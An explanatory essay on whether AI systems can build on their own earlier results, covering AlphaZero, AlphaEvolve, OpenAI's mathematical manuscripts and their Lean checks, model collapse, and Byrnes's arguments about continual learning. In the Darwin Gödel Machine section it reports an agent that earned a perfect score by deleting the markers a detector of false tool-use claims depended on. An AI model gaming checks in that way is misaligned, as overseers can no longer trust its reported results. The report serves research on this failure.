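AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each legal move, along with a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero then learns in a loop:

1. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, using the network's outputs to decide which moves to explore.
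2. The share of simulations that chose each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.
3. It plays against itself until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), where the sum runs over the legal moves a.

If the network gives a move a probability of 30 per cent and 500 of the 800 simulations start with that move, training shifts the probability towards 62.5 per cent. The next search starts from better guesses, so the same number of simulations finds stronger moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of chips.

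Training took 700,000 updates, each starting from the weights the previous one had left. An update is a much smaller step than a theorem, so this number can't be compared with the length of a chain of theorems that build on one another. But the process does accumulate knowledge. For example, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, worked out standard corner sequences that human professionals use, then later preferred its own variations.

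No person has to judge whether AlphaZero has improved, because the rules determine the result of every game. Few other subjects have a complete set of rules that a computer can apply instantly.

### Libraries of functions and lemmas

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2020, stores its results in a form people can read. It solves small programming tasks, each with examples of the correct output. It then looks for fragments that its solutions share, and adds a fragment to its library as a new function if the rewritten programs and the function together are shorter than the original programs. It also trains a network to predict which functions a new task will need.

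DreamCoder started with basic operations on lists and built a function that filters a list. It used that function to build a second one that finds the largest number, and used the second to build a third that finds the nth largest. With the third function, it could sort a list by taking the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The dependency depth is 4. The same sorting program would need 32 function calls using only the starting operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that a blind search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

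Theorem provers can do the same with lemmas, since later proofs can use any lemma that a proof checker has accepted. LEGO-Prover, which Haiming Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, added more than 20,000 lemmas and theorems to its library while working on competition problems. In one comparison, its success rate rose from 47.1 to 50.4 per cent with the new entries. Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the system in 2024 and found that it almost never reused its lemmas. They attributed most of the gain to the extra chances it had to correct itself. A growing library is therefore weak evidence that a system builds on its earlier results, unless the system is also shown to reuse the entries.

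Mathematicians and AI agents now share larger collections. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of finished proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI agents find and import existing projects, and the archive keeps these projects compatible with current versions of Lean so that new projects can use them. A separate audit documents some reuse in research-level work, but people contributed much of the archive, so this is not purely AI building on AI.

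### Programs that modify earlier programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies a similar loop to open problems. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes a change to one of them. The system runs the changed program, scores it, and stores it as a possible starting point for later changes.

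In one case, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices. After 15 successive changes, the program found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

That is an upper limit on the dependency depth, because some changes may not have needed the earlier ones. For example, one change might set better starting values and a later one might adjust the size of each update. If each would have helped without the other, they are separate improvements. But the results got worse when the researchers made AlphaEvolve start from the original program every time, so at least some of the later changes relied on earlier ones.

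AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models that proposes its changes, and cut the training time by about 1 per cent. This kind of improvement can help the next version of AlphaEvolve, but only months later, when a new model is ready.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent produced nearly every result in response to a single prompt.

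If that is accurate, most of the families have a depth of 1, because the agent started each problem from human mathematics and stopped when it was done. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating the claims about single agents as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

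Some manuscripts rely on others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two had used, so the three formed a chain of depth 2. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, partly to make their assumptions and dependencies clearer.

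*What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches the release for new mathematical methods, records dependencies for individual families. It lists families 362 and 007 as depending on no other OpenAI papers. Family 376 has nine manuscripts, some of which depend on others, but the main one is self-contained. These labels come from reading the texts, not from a complete check, so longer chains of dependence may exist.

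The most important example may involve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The release includes a proof that the function has no zeros in a whole strip of the plane where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a companion paper that makes progress on Artin's conjecture, a 1927 problem about prime numbers. If that paper uses the zeta result as a premise, the model has built one major result on another. However, the zeta result was an exception to the usual procedure, and people edited the text.

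It is also unclear how the model came to write manuscripts that depend on one another. It might have received an earlier, finished result and built on it. Or one agent might have written a long argument and divided it into several papers, which would be reasoning within a single task.

The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's claimed proofs of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. OpenAI claimed a proof in four dimensions on 6 October and a proof in all dimensions on 26 October. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, the later proof derives the Kakeya conjecture from a different statement, the local smoothing conjecture. The order of the announcements is therefore no evidence that the second proof used the first.

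### How much of the mathematics is verified

Nobody can safely build on a theorem without some reason to believe it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure, 127 of 372 problems, or 34 per cent. The two figures may count different things, and OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs. Coverage also varies by subject. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant, but only one had a Lean proof.

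A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote in Lean. Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* points out that this is convincing only if the Lean statement expresses the original problem correctly. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's release, in which a manuscript requires an object to be two-dimensional but the Lean version leaves this condition out, as the accompanying documentation acknowledges. When a theorem claims that an object exists, leaving out a condition on the object makes the verified claim weaker than the written one.

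Such mismatches seem to be uncommon but not negligible. *Paper2Lean* (2026) presents a system that translated 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean. Every project compiled, but reviewers judged 473 of the 494 declarations (95.7 per cent) faithful to the papers before correction. If ten statements in a chain each had an independent 95.7 per cent chance of being faithful, all ten would be faithful about 65 per cent of the time.

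A mistranslation between Lean and English can't invalidate later proofs if a system builds entirely in Lean, because those proofs use the statement that Lean accepted. The mistake matters when a person or an agent reads the English version and relies on a condition that nobody checked.

Reviewing the proofs takes less effort than their length suggests. *LeanReviewBench* describes a Lean project on Brownian motion, a type of random movement, in which the main theorem depends on 227 items. A tool selected 14 of them for a reader to compare with the intended meaning. Once the definitions are right, Lean can check the rest of the proof automatically.

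OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, has been the best-known test of this kind of verification. In September 2026, the company announced a proof that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop infinite values in a finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that agents spent about 88 hours on the proof and another 17 writing and checking it in Lean. Unlike most of the later manuscripts, the proof came from a large swarm of agents, which may have built extensively on one another's partial results, but only within that one project.

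*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the written proof and the Lean code do not match. In one lemma, for example, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. A successful Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, has called it "apparently" solved but still has to examine the proof.

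### What mathematicians have concluded

By late November, opinion about the larger release was mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, although some proofs may contain serious errors. Michael Douglas of Harvard University thinks the release began a new era for mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI garbage.

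Poor writing makes results harder to build on even when they are right. ACS Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. *Studying proof data with proof theory* adds that later researchers have to work out what an opaque proof depends on and what it establishes. A capable model might handle such texts better than people do, but it would still have to find the useful lemma and determine whether it is reliable.

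It is also hard to measure how much of a result comes from earlier human work, and even a new and important result can owe its main concept to people. OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent human ideas without properly citing them. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes accuse OpenAI of using their ideas and data, which the company denies.

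There is some evidence that others have built on AI results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that its May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős has already inspired further work. If people did that work, the result is a mixed chain of alternating human and AI steps. Such chains may reach many steps before any AI system builds a chain alone.

### Research agents without a proof checker

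Mathematics is unusual in having Lean, which can check proofs automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run of one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

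Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the judges may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. But an agent that stored these results and started its next project from them would have built on work that experts considered inadequate. It couldn't have detected the problem by checking that its code worked, because code can run perfectly and still answer the wrong question or be used to support a conclusion that doesn't follow from its output.

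When a machine-learning task does have an automatic score, agents can make a series of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own harness while its language model stays fixed. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, has that agent propose and write a change to its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. It then adds versions that still work to the archive.

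After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a test of real software repairs, up from 20 per cent for the first version. Its improvements included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The researchers also ran two controls, and both did worse. In one, a fixed agent proposed all the changes, so improvements to the coding agent could not make later proposals better. In the other, the system always modified the latest version. The first control is evidence that the system built on its earlier results, since better agents appear to have found better changes. The second suggests that the most useful starting point is often an older version, which a system that kept only its latest result would have lost.

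A separate experiment in the same work showed that automatic scores can be misleading. The researchers were trying to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. Later versions could have inherited the trick if nobody had read the code.

### Training on one's own conclusions

Storing a system's conclusions in a library or an archive leaves the language model unchanged, but a developer could also put them into the model's weights. For example, a million copies of a model might each work for a week, and the developer could train the next model on what they wrote. Supporters compare this to each human generation teaching the next.

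Training on everything a model writes would achieve nothing in the ideal case. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability after training. With unlimited samples, training minimises

−Σ p(y) log q(y)

This is lowest when q equals p. The model already gives exactly those probabilities, so training has no reason to change them.

Developers often adjust the model's probabilities, p, before sampling, using a setting called temperature, T. This makes the probability of each answer y proportional to p(y)^(1/T). T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values favour the answers that were already most likely. Real systems apply temperature to one token at a time, but this example simplifies by applying it to two complete answers. Suppose the right answer starts at 40 per cent and the wrong one at 60. The table shows the probability of the right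 answer after repeated training on the model's own samples. In the last column, the developer trains only on answers that pass a check, which accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones.

| Rounds of training | T = 1, no check | T = 0.5, no check | T = 1, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 86% |
| 2 | 40% | 16% | 98% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% | 99.8% |

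Without a check, a low temperature turns a mild preference for the wrong answer into near certainty. The check reverses this because each round multiplies the odds of the right answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9. But the check doesn't change the odds if it accepts this particular wrong answer as often as the right one, which can happen when a model checks its own work.

Steven Byrnes argues that a model trained on its own conclusions would get worse in the long run, even if it thought for a while before writing up each conclusion and then trained on the conclusion without the thinking. He allows that this might work a little, but some conclusions would be mistaken. Training would make the model confident in those mistakes, which would lead it to make more.

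Experiments have produced a decline of this kind, though partly for a different reason. Real training uses a limited number of samples, so rare answers can disappear by chance. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 100 samples about 37 per cent of the time, and a new model trained only on those samples may never give it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each of a series of small language models on text from the one before. The rarer kinds of text vanished first, and later models wrote repetitive nonsense, a decline researchers call model collapse. In one example, a passage that began with church architecture ended up as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

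The outcome depends heavily on what happens to the older data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the original text in every round, the decline was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model with equal batches of data, the error after n rounds of replacement is n times the error after the first. If every batch stays in the training set, the multiplier is instead

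1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error has grown tenfold with replacement and by a factor of 1.55 with accumulation. Tests with language models showed the same contrast.

Keeping the old data prevents collapse but doesn't make a model better. Improvement requires a way to separate good outputs from bad ones. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a mathematical task and on news summaries. Training on unselected model outputs lowered performance, but selecting the outputs with a verifier prevented the decline, even when the verifier was imperfect.

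Byrnes's argument therefore applies best to a system that judges its own conclusions and gets no new information. It doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's search finds better moves than the network alone and the rules of the game determine who won. A research system could get new information from experiments or human reviewers. Selecting among a model's answers can only reinforce those it already sometimes gives, so a system also needs a search or an experiment to find answers it would not otherwise have considered.

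Conclusions also need to be checked before a model trains on them, because they are hard to remove from the weights. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts in a day because someone knew which two relied on the faulty one. If a model had trained on all three, deleting the files would leave the error in its weights, and nobody would have a list of the later conclusions the error had influenced.

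## Could models with fixed weights create a new field of knowledge?

Training a model on its own unchecked conclusions can make it worse, so a cautious developer might keep the weights fixed and let results accumulate outside the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine made a series of improvements this way, but it used programming concepts that its language model already had. A new field, such as linear algebra in the nineteenth century, needs concepts that no earlier text contains, many of which depend on one another. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that a model with fixed weights could not get far in developing such a field.

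### Byrnes's argument

One of Byrnes's main examples of a true learner is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. The network estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. Training moves this estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the move earned and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a move earns 1 point, the best next estimate is 5 and γ is 0.99, the target is 5.95. If the current estimate for the move is 5, training would raise it.

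Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Over millions of updates, the network can find tactics that nobody showed it. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a 2015 version of the network learned to dig a tunnel at the side so that the ball bounced around behind the wall.

Now suppose a transformer watches a deep Q-network learn Breakout and trains to predict its next move. Byrnes's argument about this imitator runs as follows:

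1. The deep Q-network improves by changing its weights over millions of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. Once the imitator's training ends, its weights are fixed. It can respond to new experience only through its activations, which are temporary.
3. Activations can reproduce a few steps of another system's learning, but not millions.
4. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps, with real changes to real weights.
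5. The imitator can therefore copy the learner as it was at a given time, but not its long development.

Byrnes's argument is about practical computers. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computation could consider every possible program, identify the deep Q-network's learning algorithm and run it. He also says readers should not conclude from the essay that language models are stupid or can't reach superintelligence.

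He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of introductory category theory, because its training data covers both. He thinks it can't imitate how Joe learns, at least not well enough to follow someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the data.

### A sealed data centre and a missing subject

Byrnes gives two thought experiments. The first draws on a description of future AI by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Suppose real geniuses lived in a sealed data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to meet in. Byrnes expects they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, but that language models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows.

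The context windows would have to be enormous. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 10 billion tokens could hold about eight months of computer work recorded as screenshots. At that rate, 100 years would take 1.5 trillion tokens, though a text record would be far smaller. A commenter on the essay objected that people also need outside data. Sealed geniuses could do a great deal of mathematics, but they would have no new measurements for testing a theory in physics.

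The second thought experiment is easier to turn into a test. A developer trains a model only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with the subject and everything derived from it removed. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, and would do no better with the notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject.

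### Learning steps inside a forward pass

In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can carry out a step of gradient descent, the usual method of training, without changing any weights. Suppose a prompt gives two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what 3 leads to. A tiny model, y = wx, starts with w = 0. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

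and the model predicts 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified attention layer gets the same answer without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives scores of 3 and 6. It then uses these scores to weight the examples' answers, 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies by 0.2 to get 6.

In this construction, each further step needs another layer, so an 80-layer network could take about 80 steps. That supports Byrnes's claim that activations can reproduce only a little learning, although researchers dispute how closely real language models follow this pattern. But the number of steps is a poor measure of how much a system learns. A network starting from random weights gains very little from each update, while a trained model can learn a lot from one sentence because its weights already encode the meanings of most of the words. Byrnes concedes that future language models might do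 as much as his sealed geniuses could in about a minute.

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit in principle, since Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can simulate any program that runs in polynomial time. A frozen model could write down a deep Q-network's weights, work out each update and write down the new values. The 2015 network had about 1.7 million weights, so a million updates would take at least 1.7 trillion tokens, counting one token per weight and none for the arithmetic.

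Byrnes considers this possibility irrelevant because a model can follow a procedure without understanding what it computes. One could reply that the whole system would still get better at Breakout, whatever the model understood, but nobody would pay for trillions of tokens to do what a short program does on one chip. The proof therefore doesn't refute Byrnes's practical claim, unless a model can find a much cheaper way to learn through text.

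### Teaching a model how to learn

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation, a less compute-intensive way to try to train a model to learn. They recorded the whole learning history of many reinforcement-learning agents, from early failures to later successes, and trained a transformer to predict each next action from the history so far. They then fixed its weights and gave it new versions of the tasks, one of which was to find an invisible goal in a dark room. The transformer improved over repeated attempts, which looks like a counterexample to Byrnes's argument.

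Byrnes doubts that it is one. The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, so the transformer may have learned how to solve that kind of task instead of how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour discovering a video-game boss's weak point can then win in five minutes, but has learned only how to beat that boss. Byrnes proposes a stricter test, in which the recorded history stops well before the teacher masters the task. A student that had learned how to learn should keep improving beyond anything it saw the teacher do. He had read three papers of this kind and found no such result.

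A commenter offered a later paper as a counterexample, then conceded that he had misread its graph. The student had probably seen the teacher's better performance later in training. He also pointed to OmniRL, a system trained on a large variety of artificial tasks. It adapts to unfamiliar tasks with its weights fixed, but does not outperform good agents trained specifically for them. OmniRL is better evidence of general learning in activations, though its tasks are still simple.

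Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained on runs of 50 steps and was still learning at step 100. The strategy only has to track how often it has tried each machine and the average payout from each, which easily fits in the network's activations. Imitating a learner can therefore work when the learner is very small. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with an internal state of a billion numbers could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights, but he doubts that training would find such a network or that it would run efficiently.

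Several readers objected that developers don't train current models by imitation alone, and that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward a model for learning as it works, for example by writing itself better explanations. Byrnes admitted he had mixed several claims together. He thinks imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do. He also holds that no training method could make frozen weights reproduce a long learning process, because reproducing it requires running its steps.

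That broader claim is hard to test. One commenter noted that ten years ago, someone could have used the same reasoning to rule out models doing eight-hour programming tasks. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. He may be right, but then success on long tasks would be evidence against his claim only if the tasks contained concepts that were absent from training.

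### Understanding a textbook in one pass

The linear algebra example depends on what a model can do with unfamiliar text. A matrix is a grid of numbers that transforms one vector into another, and an eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. Someone who doesn't know what a matrix does can't follow the definition of an eigenvector. Byrnes argues that a model would have to work out the whole chain of concepts within its fixed number of layers, and repeat that work for each token, because its weights would not have changed. A person who studied the same book for weeks would change as she read, and her own notes would start to make sense to her.

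A commenter replied that a model's written explanations could replace changes to its weights. Once the model has worked out what a matrix does, it can write a clear account in terms that suit it. In later passes, it can read that account quickly and build on it, much as it uses the stored keys and values for any earlier text. Byrnes answered that such notes are just extra pages of the textbook. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

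The disagreement is partly about how many layers a model needs to take in one new concept, which nobody has measured. The chain from vectors to eigenvectors has perhaps half a dozen steps, and large models have dozens of layers. A good explanation could fit in one pass if each concept needs two or three layers, but not if each needs 20. The earlier experiments on combining facts don't settle this, because the worst failures involved facts from separate training documents, not facts in the prompt.

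Applying a definition is also much easier than developing a subject. A model could calculate that a certain matrix turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and conclude that (1, 0) is an eigenvector. To extend the field, it would have to notice that eigenvectors are worth defining, which requires some sense of what they are useful for. The commenter thought current models were bad at building this kind of understanding in context, but that training could make them better at it, and that progress might be possible even if it was very inefficient.

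### Learning invented rules from a prompt

Tests of unfamiliar material in the context window come closest to the textbook half of Byrnes's experiment. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context. Some contexts described an invented legal system or programming language, some altered real facts, and others used very recent or obscure material. A model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

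| Model | All tasks | Applying new rule systems | Finding laws in data or reasoning about simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 8.0% |

The average for all ten models was 17.2 per cent. Few later results have been published. Wizwand's *CL-Bench*, a page that collects benchmark scores from other sources, listed best results of about 26 per cent in mid-2026. That figure is unverified and doesn't cover models released since.

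A model can understand much of the material and still score low here, because an answer has to meet every criterion and a task has 16.6 on average. A model that met each one independently 92 per cent of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Many failures were also fairly ordinary. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 per cent ignored something in the context, 62 per cent misapplied something in it and 35 per cent broke a formatting rule. Many did more than one of these.

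*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 requirements for answers and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the task or its context. Most were stated outright. Twelve methods for managing or improving the use of context gave only limited gains over supplying the full text. So the benchmark measures careful use of explicit requirements at least as much as the ability to form a new concept.

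It also can't show whether a model could absorb a whole new field. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, far less than a textbook, and a fictional legal system still has courts, statutes and precedents. The hardest category is the most relevant to discovery, because the model has to find a pattern that the text doesn't state. GPT-5.1 solved 31 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, which is poor but better than Byrnes's strongest statements would suggest. But the model may have recognised familiar kinds of laws in the new data.

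Learning a little-known human language from a prompt is a similar test. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used a grammar book, a word list and example sentences to test translation of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with these materials in its context, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit for the models they tested came from the example sentences rather than the grammatical explanations.

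### Models with a historical cut-off

To test whether models can make discoveries without modern knowledge, researchers have begun training them only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain year doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a demanding test in which a model would be trained on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who used text from before 1900. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which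 light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, though, and often just imitated the style of old physics.

The failure is weak evidence about what larger models could do. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one version of the model, lists 3.29 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens of original training data. Success would also have been hard to interpret, because Hla chose the observations and supplied a key idea.

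The largest model of this kind is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They measured how unpredictable nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model, and found a sharp rise for events after 1930. But The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* reports that some information about Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War got past the filters, for example in later prefaces to old books. Any apparent discovery by the model could come from such a leak.

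*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters that also assigned lower probabilities to later events, while a modern Llama model showed little change over time. This suggests that the cut-offs generally work, but it doesn't show that any particular idea is missing from the training data.

One experiment with talkie comes close to Byrnes's proposal. The developers put examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, in the context window and asked for new functions. *Introducing talkie* shows a correct answer. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The change was tiny, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem, but it did apply something absent from its training.

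Nobody appears to have run the full linear algebra test, and talkie's context window is too short for it. The model's download page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a limit of 2,048 tokens, enough for a few pages of a textbook. A useful test would need a model with a long context window and no knowledge of the subject, and a twin whose training data included the subject. Talkie's developers already compare it with modern twins. If the first model did nearly as well as its twin with the textbook in its context window, Byrnes would be wrong. If it succeeded only after being trained on the textbook, that would support his view that understanding has to be in the weights.

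Zahavy (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a language model could create a field. *LLMs can't jump* argues that language models lack a way to make what Einstein called the jump from experience to new axioms. A model might derive the consequences of general relativity from the theory's assumptions, but Einstein had too little data to find those assumptions by looking for patterns. This is a position paper about one historical case. It attributes the problem to how models form hypotheses, so changing the weights might not solve it.

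According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT considers the AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May 2026 a true conceptual advance, because the AI introduced small new abstractions on the way to its answer. It still drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. In a separate study, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems, and it came up with a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system instead of one law for all of them.

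### Can a series of releases learn?

A single model doesn't have to do everything if its successors can take over its work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and regular model releases could provide most of what people want from continual learning. After finishing a task, a model writes short memories that stay in the context window and detailed documentation that it can look up.

The essay gives an example with invented numbers. A model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half fills up in

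500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the company has released a better model, which is given the memories and shortens them. If it cut them to 250,000 tokens and its context window was 250,000 tokens longer, it would have room for another 50 days. The model could also write only 1,000 tokens a day, which would make the original space last more than a year.

The essay also suggests training models to write better memories by testing whether those memories help new copies perform better. Its author calls this a sketch and had not tried it. The example is mainly about information for a job, such as a company's preferences. According to the essay, real gains in intelligence come only with the next model.

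A commenter in another discussion made the stronger claim that successive models could accumulate knowledge as human generations do, with each starting from what the previous one learned. *Prosaic Continual Learning* notes that if the time between model releases shrank to a day or an hour, this would be practically the same as continual learning.

This reply fits Byrnes's view that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if its training data contains many examples of their correct use. If one model could produce a few new concepts and enough good examples of their use, a successor trained on those examples would have the concepts in its weights. Byrnes also accepts that repeated training of this kind counts as continual learning, so his argument about imitators doesn't rule it out.

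He answers that training a successor on a model's work amounts to training the model on its own work, so mistakes could become fixed and lead to more mistakes. When a commenter pointed to a mathematical system that seemed to accumulate results, he replied that it relied on Lean to decide which proofs were valid, whereas people developed mathematics for centuries without such a tool. That difference is real, but successive models wouldn't have to work as people did. They could use proof checkers where possible, and outside experiments in many other fields. The objection is strongest for new definitions and research directions, because no automatic check can establish their value.

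The comparison with human generations also leaves out how an idea first arises. Somebody had to develop the idea of matrices before anyone could teach it, and that person's brain changed during the work. In a series of fixed models, each new concept has to come from a model that doesn't yet have it in its weights. This may be possible if fields can grow in steps small enough for a model to make with what it learns in context. It would fail if some important concepts make sense only after years of work that can't be divided up and checked along the way.

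So far, people have also done much of the learning between releases. They read complaints, choose the training data, correct faults and decide whether the new model is better. A company's models can improve from year to year this way, but the sealed data centre would have nobody to do that work.

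## Is continual learning needed for transformative AI, and what would it add?

AI companies can go on employing people to correct their models between releases, so AI might transform the economy before any model could manage without them. Whether it needs continual learning first depends on what it has to do. People who call continual learning necessary may be making any of three claims:

- **Economic use:** companies can't replace most office workers with AI systems until those systems learn on the job.
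- **AI research:** AI systems can't take over the development of better AI systems until they learn continually.
- **Open-ended science:** AI systems can't keep founding new fields, each building on the last, without continual learning.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights, for example, concerns open-ended science and doesn't imply that a company couldn't automate its accounts. The claim about AI research matters most for forecasts because, if it is false, automated researchers could develop continual learning themselves, and the other two limits might not last long.

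### Why AI might have to learn on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for the economic claim in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2 June 2025), where he called the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". He later defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to completely automate about 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones improved, but the model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

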